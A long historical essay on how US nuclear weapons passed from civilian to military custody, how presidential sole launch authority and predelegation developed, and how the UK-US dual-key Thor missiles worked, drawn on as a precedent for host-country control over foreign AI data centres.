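In January 1959, after the Commission agreed, Eisenhower approved military custody of all weapons at military bases and on ships, whatever their yield. He ordered the transfer on 26 February. The Commission kept only a reserve at storage sites in the United States, even though the total stockpile grew from 7,402 weapons in mid-1958 to 12,305 a year later.

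The two agencies tightened the emergency procedure once the reserve was a small part of the stockpile. From March 1960, after someone had declared an emergency, the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority had to order the release, and every order needed the code word. This closed the gap in the air-defence form.

The Commission resisted again in the first weeks of John F. Kennedy's presidency. On 16 January 1961, four days before he left office, Eisenhower had directed it to transfer another large group of weapons. On 7 February its acting chairman told Kennedy that the Commission would wait a reasonable period so that he could review the order. The commissioners worried about sending more weapons to Western Europe and about eroding civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested that the Commission was acting unilaterally. Roswell Gilpatrick, the deputy secretary of defense, disagreed in writing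 that transferring weapons to his department eroded civilian control at all.

Kennedy approved the plan on 20 May, with two conditions. The military could not use it to send additional weapons for allied forces, and a "substantial reserve" had to remain at the national storage sites. Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's new chairman, released a first group of weapons and held back the rest until the White House explained what the second condition meant. Gilpatrick replied on 22 June that the existing plan satisfied it, and the White House told the Commission to go ahead.

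The Commission had delayed a presidential directive for more than three months, and part of it for longer. The delay had a modest practical effect, except on the central war plan, because weapons production was so far behind schedule that many of the bombs did not yet exist. It succeeded because it gave a new president the chance to reconsider his predecessor's order. It is poor evidence that the Commission could have held out against the president who gave the order if he had still been in office.

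Five years later the Commission itself proposed giving up its remaining weapons. Under plans for 1966, it was to hold about 1,800 weapons, some 6 percent of the stockpile, all at eight sites run by the Department of Defense. Seaborg wrote in July 1966 that a complete transfer would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. The agencies spent the winter arguing over how to describe the Commission's continuing duties, because the department feared that the Commission's own summary of them would become dogma. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, and both sides signed the new agreement in March. The Commission still helped produce and modify weapons and check their quality, but it no longer had custody of any finished ones.

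### What the Joint Committee could do

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could hold hearings, write legislation and demand information for Congress, but it had no vote on transfers of weapons to American forces. Section 6(a) left those decisions to the president, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the rule almost unchanged. Committee members Chet Holifield and Melvin Price warned in 1954 that the military would steadily seek more control over weapons as it came to treat them as conventional. The committee did secure a requirement in the new law that the Department of Defense keep it fully and currently informed, as the Commission already had to.

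The department's history contains no sign that the committee delayed any transfer from the Commission to American forces. The committee held hearings on the stockpile in 1956 and 1957, at which General James Gavin put the Army's total requirement at 151,000 weapons, and the transfers continued. The Commission informed the committee before the change of custody in February 1959, and the committee did not stop the change.

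The committee had more influence where foreign governments were involved, because military cooperation agreements had to be submitted to it for a waiting period, and from 1958 Congress could block them. Late in 1959, during a dispute over arming allied aircraft, its objections held up a programme for the Genie, a nuclear air-to-air rocket, and the programme ran out of money the following summer. The committee's 1960 inspection of bases in Europe led to tighter controls on the weapons there, but none were returned to civilian custody. In its report, the committee complained that the department often told it about major changes only when asked. This limited how well the committee, which had no veto, could oversee the department.

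### Why civilian custody ended

Wellerstein gives three connected reasons for the transfer to the military. The Cold War made fast use seem more important, later commissioners resisted it less than Lilienthal had, and new weapon designs made divided custody harder to maintain.

The need for readiness explains why custody moved to the military better than it explains when. Readiness was an argument for every transfer, and a surprise attack became much easier to imagine after the Soviet test of August 1949. But the services had been making the same argument since 1947. Truman rejected it during the Berlin blockade, when war seemed close, so a crisis could give a president a reason to transfer weapons without forcing him to do it.

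The Commission's resolve had a limited effect on the transfers. When it opposed giving up thermonuclear weapons in 1955, Eisenhower let it keep them, and when it stalled in 1961, Kennedy attached conditions. But it agreed to the main transfers in 1950, 1953 and 1954. The Guam decision does not fit this explanation well, because Dean and his colleagues cared a great deal about custody and Truman did not ask them. The growth of the stockpile probably also weakened the Commission's resolve. A Department of Defense study in 1952 predicted that storing the weapons would soon be "big business", for which the Commission did not have the staff.

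The technical explanation for the transfer is that sealed-pit weapons could not be divided between the two agencies. When a bomb had a removable nuclear capsule, civilians could keep the capsule while the military held the rest. On later bombs of this kind, such as the Mark 5, the crew could insert the capsule in flight. A sealed-pit weapon leaves the factory with its core already inside, so the Commission could either keep the whole weapon, away from the forces that would use it, or let the military hold it ready on a missile or an aircraft.

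This made the old division impossible, but it was already failing. The weapons in the large transfers of 1953 and 1954 still had separate nuclear components, as did the high-yield bombs that caused so much trouble in 1956, when the Air Force wanted complete weapons on its aircraft before an order came. Once a core had to be in place in advance, civilians could not withhold it much more easily than one sealed inside the weapon.

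Wellerstein adds that design was partly a choice and could have been different if civilian custody had been the main concern. The arrangements for allied forces support him. American custodians kept the arming plugs for some sealed-pit weapons that allied crews would fire, as the federal detachments did at National Guard sites. The government thus found another part to withhold when it wanted to stop a foreign army from controlling the weapons, and a Commission employee could in principle have held the same plug at an American base.

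The Department of Defense maintained that removing a vital part of the warhead from the Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe would delay a launch too long and might make the system less safe. By the mid-1960s the United States also had Titan and Minuteman missiles in silos and Polaris missiles in submarines, all with their warheads attached, and the time for a decision had fallen from hours to minutes. The Department and the Atomic Energy Commission accepted that keeping those warheads in the Commission's custody, with its release procedures, would seriously weaken deterrence.

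## How the decision to use nuclear weapons became the president's alone

The rule that only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons stayed in place as the weapons moved from the Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. The rule was established slightly later than the bomb itself. The War Department issued the order to bomb Hiroshima in August 1945, and President Truman neither wrote nor signed it.

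### Truman and the Hiroshima order

On 25 April 1945, within two weeks of taking office, Truman read a memorandum on the atomic bomb by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build it. Groves assumed the country would use the bomb, and wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Knight-Boyle traces the order to use it through the War Department's cables. On 22 July General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked his deputy for a draft, which Groves wrote. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, approved it on 25 July. Under the order, General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces, was to drop the first bomb on one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. Further bombs were to follow as soon as they were ready.

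Truman insisted in his memoirs that the final decision on where and when to use the bomb had been his. Groves remembered the president's part as "one of noninterference", and the documents support Groves's account. On 31 July Stimson wrote to Truman that he had learned only the day before that the attack might come as early as 1 August. Truman knew of the plan, agreed to it and could have stopped it, so he shares the responsibility. But the attacks could go ahead without a further order from him. The message informing him of the Hiroshima bombing also said that Spaatz had orders to continue "unless otherwise instructed".

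Wellerstein thinks Truman probably believed that Hiroshima was a military base, learned otherwise two days after the attack, and had no warning about Nagasaki. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported to Marshall that a third bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall replied by hand on the memorandum: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President."

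That same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman did so because he found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids" (quoted in Wellerstein 2018, *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*). Knight-Boyle thinks Japan's offer to surrender, made early that morning, likely also played a part.

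Marshall's note required the president's order for any further atomic bombing of Japan, whereas the military had previously been free to drop bombs as they became ready unless he stepped in. But the note applied only to Japan, and nobody turned it into a general rule for another three years.

### NSC-30 and the statement of November 1950

Early in 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning an atomic strike force, expected his orders to come from a very high level, "probably" the president. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, treats "probably" as a sign of how unsettled it was who would give the order. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, asked who could authorise an atomic attack, and the State Department replied that the question had never officially come before it.

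The answer came that September in NSC-30, a paper by the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior advisers on defence and foreign affairs. NSC-30 recommends against deciding in advance whether, when or how to use atomic weapons. It argues that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, that the military would plan to use the bomb with or without a formal decision, and that a public debate might lead the Soviet Union to doubt that the United States would use it. But paragraph 13 assigns the decision to the president, to be made "when he considers such decision to be required".

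That wording lets the president judge even whether a decision is needed. The paper gives Congress, the Commission and the Council itself no role in the decision. Choosing targets remained mainly a military task, with some political guidance. Truman tacitly approved the paper, according to Wellerstein, and it stayed top secret.

The public heard of the rule on 30 November 1950 because Truman misstated it at a press conference. (Knight-Boyle dates the statement to 1946.) Chinese armies had just driven back the United Nations forces in Korea. According to the transcript published by the Truman Library (1950), Truman said that use of the atomic bomb had always been under active consideration and that the field commander, then General MacArthur, would control how the weapons were used, "as he always has". The White House corrected him later that day, saying that "by law" only the president could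 authorise the bomb's use and that he had not done so.

### What the law says and does not say

No statute said that. The Atomic Energy Act covered only the delivery of weapons to the military, so *The President and the Bomb* calls the words "by law" incorrect. Officials may have been referring to legal custody of the bombs, which a spokesman pointed out belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, according to *Truman's Statement Clarified*, a news report from Washington on Papers Past.

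In November 1950 this argument was nearly sound, because the Commission still held every nuclear capsule and no general could get one without the president's approval. It became weaker as soon as complete weapons went to the Air Force on Guam. Truman told the Commission's chairman about that transfer on 6 April 1951, but six days later a State Department paper still claimed that the power to decide on use was the president's "by statute".

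The Congressional Research Service gives the modern constitutional justification, describing the authority as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. According to The President and the Bomb, that argument appeared only after Truman had reserved the decision for himself. He did so because he feared what others, above all the military, might do with the bomb, and he and his advisers set the rule by guidance and directive. No statute names the president as the only person who can order nuclear use, and none requires anyone else's agreement. The Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier, apart from the laws of armed conflict, to a president's using nuclear weapons first.

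The Constitution settles who inherits the power to order a nuclear strike, and since 1967 the Twenty-fifth Amendment has set out how a vice president takes over from a president who cannot do the job. Senior officials can still get the succession wrong. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts that on the day Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters that he was in charge at the White House and placed himself next in line after the vice president. The next day Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger sent him a copy of a Defense Department directive to remind him of the chain of command.

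That directive defined the "National Command Authority" as the president and the secretary of defense, or their authorised successors. This wording may have encouraged the common but mistaken belief that the secretary must agree to a launch. The 1952 custody concepts had already put the secretary in the chain, but with only the authority the president conferred.

A president could change such a rule with another directive, for example by requiring a second signature, but the next president could cancel that requirement just as easily.

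### From restraint to speed

Truman took the decision to use nuclear weapons away from the generals to make nuclear use less likely. In a passage Knight-Boyle quotes, former secretary of defense William Perry and Tom Collina write that the original rationale had "nothing to do with the need to use them quickly". In the late 1940s, Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war.

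By 1957 it planned on two hours of warning. Long-range missiles then cut this to about 30 minutes, or perhaps 15 for missiles from submarines near the coast. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. Even people who want to limit sole authority accept that there would be no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack. The usual defence of the rule today is therefore that only a person deciding alone could act quickly enough.

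The older argument for sole authority depends on the president being more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the generals, as Truman was. The argument from speed is that requiring anyone else's consent would delay a response. It works with any president the military can reach, but it applies only when an attack is already under way, while the president's sole authority also covers a first strike.

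The need for speed can also be a reason to let military officers decide instead of the president. An officer who sees bombers on his radar can act sooner than anyone in Washington, and in the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave some officers permission to use nuclear weapons without waiting for Washington.

### Permission in advance

In February 1956 Eisenhower suggested to the National Security Council that a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him would use every weapon he had. The next month Eisenhower approved a policy paper, *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* (1956), under which the president would decide any advance authorisation to use nuclear weapons.

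According to Knight-Boyle, the first such authorisation came on 19 April 1956 and allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against enemy bombers attacking American territory. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that Eisenhower approved instructions for these forces in late 1956, so the detailed rules probably came some months after the permission.

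In May 1957 Eisenhower signed a much broader authorisation, and his officials spent more than two years turning it into instructions. The final version, which he approved in late 1959, went to the heads of Strategic Air Command and of the European and Atlantic commands, among others. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the events that could bring it into force:

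- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
- an attack on a major American force
- a major assault by "Sino-Soviet forces" on foreign territory where major American forces were stationed
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself

A commander could then use nuclear weapons if he had no time or no means to get a decision from the president or a successor. His authority ended once he could communicate with one of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* also required the commander to confirm, by procedures the president had approved, that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened before he retaliated for it.

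For forces overseas, the instructions hardly distinguished between nuclear and conventional attacks. Burr notes that if the armies of the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it matched his view of deterrence and the war plans of the time.

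President Eisenhower tried to limit the danger of delegating nuclear authority by wording the instructions carefully and restricting who could read them. In June 1958 he said that delegating authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. According to the National Security Archive, he also did not want those commanders to pass the authority down without his approval, for instance to the general commanding the Seventh Army in Europe. In November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they were all of "one mind" about what the text meant.

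These precautions relied on a few officers interpreting the instructions as Eisenhower did. Earlier in 1959, he had given the military custody of every nuclear weapon at its bases, so the same officers now had both the weapons and permission to use them.

In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a thermonuclear war. Under these orders, the subordinate would have been acting with the president's permission. Kennedy nevertheless left them in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

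In January 1963, according to the National Security Archive, Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and he concluded that only the president should decide on a launch. In March 1964, however, he recommended updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, and Lyndon Johnson approved them. During that year's election campaign, Johnson told a crowd that no president could "divest himself of the responsibility for such a decision". This was formally true, since the commanders' authority came from him, but he had already let them make the decision in some circumstances.

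### Furtherance

The orders code-named "Furtherance" were meant to keep the chain of command from breaking down if an attack had killed the president or nobody could find him. According to Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, they required a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever was responsible, even if the original attack was conventional or an accident. Knight-Boyle dates this instruction to 1957.

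The 1959 instructions left a commander to judge whether nuclear use was necessary, while Furtherance required him to carry out the largest plan available. A single stray missile on Washington could in principle have led the United States to destroy two countries, including one that had no part in the launch.

Johnson and his advisers discussed the problem on 14 October 1968 (*Notes of the President's Meeting*, 1968). Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, proposed three changes. The response could be directed at either the Soviet Union or China instead of both, and it could be limited. A conventional attack would receive a conventional response. Two documents of instructions would replace the existing one. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the existing arrangement dangerous. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said all the chiefs and commanders had been consulted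 and recommended approval. Johnson ordered the changes.

The reform took away a commander's permission to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. But it gave him more to decide after a nuclear attack, because he now had to work out who had attacked and how large the response should be. This was much safer than an order to attack everyone, since he might be wrong about the facts.

Most of what came later is still secret. The researcher Bruce Blair found that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. The last formal authority Knight-Boyle can identify gave the North American air defence commander restricted permission to use low-yield weapons, and it appears to have ended in 1992. Kos and Gibbons write that Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, reportedly rolled predelegation back. The accounts may differ because Clinton ended other permissions that remain classified,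 or one of them may be slightly wrong. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, which now controls the country's nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officials gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

### Power that moved up and down one line

From Marshall's note to the end of predelegation, each change shifted authority between the president and the officers below him. Truman reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself, Eisenhower delegated part of it, Johnson narrowed that delegation, and later presidents ended it. None of these changes gave anyone else a veto. Britain had held one under a 1943 agreement that lapsed after the war.

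Predelegation did not alter the principle either, because commanders could use the weapons only with permission a president had given in advance. It allowed more people to start a nuclear war without giving anyone new power to prevent one. Ending it made an unauthorised or mistaken launch by a commander less likely, but did not protect against a reckless order from the president.

Subordinates also had influence because they wrote the war plans. When the military briefed Richard Nixon on the national war plan, the smallest attack in it used 1,750 nuclear weapons. Nixon ordered limited options in January 1974, but the plan issued in 1976 still had none, according to Kos and Gibbons. Franklin Miller, a civilian official at the Pentagon in the 1980s, recalled that his office waited months for replies to its requests for details of the plan, then was told it had "no need to know". His team did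 not get the access it needed to fix this until 1985. For decades, then, a president could refuse to use nuclear weapons but had little chance of ordering a small attack from the prepared plans, and the planners' influence did not make a catastrophic attack any harder to order.

### The presidents' own doubts

Kos and Gibbons studied every administration from Truman's to Biden's and found that the war plans horrified many of the presidents who saw them. Eisenhower told an aide that his briefing frightened the devil out of him. George H. W. Bush asked why the country needed so many weapons. Kennedy came closest to questioning the president's sole authority, saying in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, but "history had given him this power". At another meeting he called it insane that two men on opposite sides of the world could decide to end civilisation.

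Kos and Gibbons suggest that making one person responsible for the decision has had a sobering effect and may have strengthened the norm against using nuclear weapons first. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the fear of retaliation, which would also influence a committee. They also write that no president has seriously contemplated a first strike on another nuclear-armed state. That claim depends heavily on what counts as "seriously", because Nixon later told *Time* magazine that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times. Two of those occasions were the Middle East war of 1973 and border disputes in China, either of which could have brought in a nuclear-armed opponent.

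None of these presidents gave up the power. Jimmy Carter said that the horror of nuclear war was constantly on his mind, and he prepared for the duty more diligently than most. In October 1977 he became the first president to take part in a nuclear war game, which simulated a missile attack on the United States. Afterwards he asked for the attack options on a single sheet of paper, and he appears to have reduced the number of people on the emergency call.

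## Weapons that needed two governments to fire

Between 1959 and 1963, eastern England held sixty American nuclear missiles that no American president could have fired alone. A British officer acting on orders from London had to turn a key for each launch. This is the closest nuclear precedent for a host government being able to block the use of someone else's system, as a government might one day be able to do with foreign-owned AI data centres on its territory. Many allies had only a promise that Washington would consult them. Britain had promises for some weapons and keys for others, so the two arrangements can be compared.

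### A veto on paper

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill made the first and strongest promise in the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), agreeing not to use the atomic bomb against third parties "without each other's consent". Before Hiroshima, American officials told British officials of the decision to use the bomb, and the British did not object. Michaels, in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, considers it debatable whether an objection would have changed anything. Britain controlled neither the bombs nor the aircraft, so it could have done little more than protest.

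The veto ended in a trade of uranium for information. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* describes the trade from the American side. After the war, Britain wanted technical help with the plutonium reactors it had decided to build, and the United States wanted ore. The two countries had split new supplies equally since July 1946, and stocks were piling up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Under an arrangement of 7 January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed. The Americans then shared less information than Britain had hoped.

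In December 1950, Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, tried to regain some of what Britain had lost. He reached Washington four days after Truman's press-conference remarks about using the bomb in Korea. In a private talk, Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. According to the American diplomat Philip Jessup, Truman replied that if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down wouldn't make it better.

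Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, then told Attlee that the public statement should not contain a commitment to consult in advance (University of Toronto Libraries, *Truman-Attlee Discussions*). In the communiqué of 8 December, Truman expressed only a desire to keep the prime minister informed (Truman Library, 1950). The change from consulting to informing left Truman free to act without waiting for Attlee's answer.

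Herbert Morrison, the foreign secretary, asked again for consultation in September 1951, according to Jessup in *US-UK Consultation on Atomic Warfare*. Jones (2011), in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, finds the same pattern through 1954, with British governments pressing for a formal agreement and the Americans determined to decide alone.

### "A matter for joint decision"

Attlee's government reached an agreement with the United States about American bases in Britain, and Churchill confirmed it in January 1952. The use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in the light of the circumstances at the time. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told the House of Commons in May 1960 that the agreement was not limited to nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1960).

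A joint decision is more than consultation, because either side can withhold its agreement. But the formula applied only to the use of the bases, so a president could still launch a nuclear attack from anywhere else. Its reference to "circumstances" also left room to argue that there had been no time to seek agreement. Eisenhower, whom Michaels quotes, thought the United States could not wholly disregard British views if war broke out in the normal way, but would have to act at once after "a Pearl Harbor type of attack."

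By 1958 both governments needed a procedure that would work at short notice. British officials argued in an *Aide Memoire* that May that ordinary consultation would be enough if the West was deciding whether to use strategic nuclear weapons first. The difficult case was if the Soviet Union had already launched an attack. Robert Murphy, for the United States, and Sir Patrick Dean, for Britain, settled the procedure on 7 June.

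The Murphy-Dean agreement, set out in the US and UK governments' *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958), covered American strategic bombers in Britain, the missiles soon to arrive there, and British bombers with American weapons. The president and the prime minister would "speak personally with each other" and decide together on their use. The procedure did not apply to American forces outside Britain, and the United States kept the right to withdraw its units from British bases and redeploy them. If the prime minister refused, the president could therefore, given time, move the American bombers and use them from somewhere else.

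Under the annex on American procedure, the president speaks to the prime minister, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then order the attack "upon the President's authorization". None of the published steps requires an American officer to hear from the British or to check that they agreed. The head of Strategic Air Command could send his alert bombers towards their targets on warning alone, as far as a line they could not cross without further orders, so some might have left Britain before the two leaders had spoken.

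Jones (2024) reports in *A matter of joint decision* that successive presidents and prime ministers reaffirmed the agreement. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson and Harold Wilson extended it to forces assigned to or earmarked for NATO commanders, but only to forces in Britain and British territorial waters.

### What NATO promised in Athens

The other allies wanted a voice too. Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, had offered the slogan "No annihilation without consultation" in 1954. In May 1962 NATO ministers meeting in Athens adopted guidelines that sorted the problem by type of attack:

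- After a Soviet nuclear attack, the chances to consult would be "extremely limited".
- After a large conventional attack, NATO "anticipated" consultation.
- After a smaller or more ambiguous attack that conventional forces could not hold, a decision to use nuclear weapons would be "subject to prior consultation" in the alliance's council.

The commitment was firmest where nuclear use was least likely to be urgent. Even there, it was only a commitment to consult, which let allies give their views but not vote, and the guidelines set out no procedure for doing so. Washington also agreed that year to consult the council about nuclear use anywhere in the world, "if time permitted". An American policy paper of 1958 had already explained the limit, calling it imperative not to make it appear that the council, or any one ally, had a veto.

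Some allies did not want a veto. Danish officials worried in the 1950s that if voters knew Denmark could influence the decision, they would press it to oppose nuclear use. West German officials feared that a slow decision would mean more destruction inside Germany, and that several fingers on the "safety catch" would weaken deterrence. A 1971 agreement between Britain and West Germany was unusually explicit that the prime minister had to consult the chancellor before releasing British nuclear weapons stored in Germany, but did not need his consent.

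Some proposals went further. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that five NATO members should decide by majority vote in wartime whether to use nuclear weapons. Three non-nuclear states could then have outvoted the United States and Britain, which owned the weapons. Michaels calls the idea scarcely credible, and it is hard to see how the three could have made an American crew fire.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 suggests how little consultation Britain could expect in a crisis. Kennedy promised to telephone Macmillan before doing anything drastic. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) recounts that Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, advised that this did not mean "we shall be consulted". He added that if Macmillan asked for more time, Kennedy would conclude that Britain had wanted to "chicken out". An American attack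 on Cuba would not have needed British bases, so no right of joint decision applied. Still, Britain had the best access to the president of any ally, and its own officials expected to hear of a decision after he had made it.

### Two keys for the Thor missiles

The missiles in eastern England were Thors, with a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead of 1.44 megatons. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had made Washington eager to deploy them. Britain's Labour opposition was attacking the government for having so little control over American nuclear operations. British negotiators therefore wanted a clause on missiles at American bases that would "at least appear" to give Britain some physical control. A January 1958 draft went further and set out a dual-key procedure, in which each government had to act before a missile could be used.

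The final agreement of 22 February 1958 used almost the same words as the understanding on the bomber bases. Launching the Thor missiles was to be "a matter for joint decision", in the light of the circumstances and the NATO treaty's promise of mutual defence. The arrangements differed in who would carry out the decision. An American bomber in Suffolk had an American crew that would obey an American order whether or not the British government had agreed. RAF crews operated the Thors, but Americans controlled the warheads.

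The missile squadrons received an American order from Strategic Air Command, through the headquarters of its 7th Air Division in Britain, and a British order from the Air Ministry, through RAF Bomber Command. During the countdown, which took about fifteen minutes, the crew checked the equipment, pulled back the shelter, raised and fuelled the missile, and switched it to internal power. In the last phase the launch codes arrived and the two officers turned their keys.

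The British key started the launch sequence, and the American key armed the warhead. Turning only the American key would have armed a warhead on a missile that stayed on the ground, while turning only the British key could at most have launched a missile whose warhead would not explode. A nuclear attack with these missiles therefore required both governments to agree.

The American half of this arrangement weakened soon after deployment was completed in April 1960. The first plan was to store the warheads away from the missiles and fit them in a crisis. That would have taken 24 hours from the main bases, or 57 from a central store at Lakenheath, whereas missiles with warheads already fitted could be ready in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so storing the warheads separately would have made the missiles largely useless. In May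 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently, as had been decided for American bombers that needed their cores loaded before an alert.

American law still required the United States to keep custody of the warheads. According to a letter sent to Secretary of State Christian Herter that month, a warhead was now part of a missile that another country operated, and the only real American control was one of the two firing keys. If that key gave the United States exclusive custody, according to the letter, the ally with the other key could claim exclusive custody as well.

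The dual key also governed only firing, so it did not stop either side from taking other dangerous steps alone, such as raising the alert. During the Cuban crisis Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of Bomber Command, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to readiness by telephone, apparently without consulting the Americans. The 7th Air Division would have known, but Twigge and Scott cite Scott Sagan's finding that no available record shows that senior officials in Washington knew.

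### Warheads for other allies

Elsewhere in NATO the second "key" was usually possession of the warhead. In December 1957 the alliance agreed that the United States would stockpile warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in wartime. The ally supplied the aircraft or missile and its crew. American custodians held the warhead until the president authorised its transfer, and the allied government then had to decide whether its forces would use it. The United States used a similar method with its own National Guard missile units.

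How much control a dual key gave the ally depended on whose orders its forces obeyed. British and American national headquarters controlled the Thor missiles. The 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey came under NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, and there was concern that European units might fire on his orders before their own governments had approved. In 1967 West Germany proposed that Bonn should have to confirm any selective nuclear use by German forces under his command. Italy, which already had a dual key for the Jupiters, had by then obtained a right to authorise the use of every nuclear weapon on its soil. American officials had first offered a vague reference to NATO procedures, but gave way when the Italians were not satisfied.

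Other host governments had no such right. A Kennedy-era document described by the National Security Archive (2020) lists the governments the United States had to consult about nuclear use. It also covers American deployments in countries whose governments the United States believed it did not need to consult.

The need to react quickly also put pressure on American custody of air-defence weapons. A June 1959 US Department of Defense memorandum considered RAF fighters carrying American nuclear weapons. The fighters might have to fire before the president could authorise a transfer. Under the proposed solution, "control without physical custody", the president would give permission beforehand and a senior American commander would confirm that the target was hostile. The American veto would then have depended on British pilots waiting for that confirmation.

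### Taking the other side's key

Britain could more plausibly have seized the American key to a Thor missile than the United States could have seized the British one. Twigge and Scott think it "virtually inconceivable" that the United States could have overridden the British veto, because only one American serviceman took part in each launch. He would have had to overpower or replace a British crew on a British base, then operate alone a missile that took a crew to prepare.

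The RAF would have had an easier time getting around the American key. The American officer was surrounded by RAF men, and his key was normally in a safe, though the Americans wore their keys around their necks during the Cuban crisis. The missiles never received coded locks. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed one by leaning on the American keyway, a fault that engineers then corrected on all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that devising ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses to fix. Twigge and Scott conclude that British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles in a crisis, but find no suggestion that any crew considered it.

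So the host had a stronger physical veto than the owner, contrary to what one might expect. The same was probably true wherever a few American guards looked after warheads inside an allied base. During the Cuban crisis, Kennedy and his advisers worried a good deal about unauthorised use of the Jupiters in Turkey. Such worries, which a congressional inspection of European bases had sharpened in 1960, led to coded locks on weapons for allied forces.

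### Why the British veto held, and why it covered so little

The British key was a stronger check on the president than any domestic control over American weapons up to that time. The Atomic Energy Commission's custodians could refuse to give bombs to a military officer, but the president could direct the Commission to hand them over. He could not order a British launch officer to turn the key, nor could he dismiss the officer or appoint a more willing superior.

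This protection depended on Britain's control of its own forces. Cross had delegated authority to attack the Soviet Union under certain conditions, so the person who released the British key might not always have been a minister. A separate chain of command would also have meant little without British crews at the missiles. Britain had much the same right to a joint decision on using the American bombers, but it had no crews aboard to enforce it.

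A host government can sometimes obtain a physical veto without a key. When the United States deployed cruise missiles to Britain in the 1980s, crews were meant to drive them to firing areas outside the bases, which required help from the British authorities. A 1985 Senate report, cited by Michaels, called this "an effective potential veto". The veto was imperfect because the missiles could technically be fired from inside their bases.

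The greatest weakness of any host's veto was that the owner had other weapons. In October 1962 the United States had an estimated 5,000 warheads that could strike the Soviet Union, and Britain's sixty keys covered just over 1 percent of them. Britain could have stopped a president from launching the Thors, which mattered a great deal to people living near the missiles, but the president could still have started a nuclear war with other weapons.

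The bases gave Britain the same limited power in 2026, in a war fought without nuclear weapons. The British government initially refused President Donald Trump's request to use its bases against Iran (Chatham House, *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line*, 2026), and the United States and Israel attacked without them. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, told Parliament that Britain had stayed out deliberately and that Trump disagreed (Starmer, in *Middle East*). On 1 March he accepted a new request to use the bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", destroying Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers (UK government, *PM statement on Iran*, 2026). His successor, Andy Burnham, continued a similar policy in July (The Jerusalem Post, *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*).

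The refusal kept Britain out of the first strikes but did not prevent them. Chatham House also doubts that the later permission could realistically separate defensive missions from others in a theatre of war. A host can refuse to let an aircraft use a runway, but once it agrees, the crew flies under American orders and the host can only withdraw permission for the next flight.

Either the owner or the host can also have the weapons removed. Britain decided in July 1962 to give up the Thors, which its defence minister considered expensive and unsuited to a second strike, and the last left service in August 1963. An owner's threat to remove its weapons matters more to a host that wants them for its own protection, as Britain generally did. In 1983 British ministers considered asking for a dual key on the new cruise missiles. They decided against it, partly because Italy would then want one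 too and because the request would imply that Britain "had lost confidence" in the Americans.

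## Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States developed it mainly for weapons on allied bases, because a lock still works even if someone overpowers the guards.

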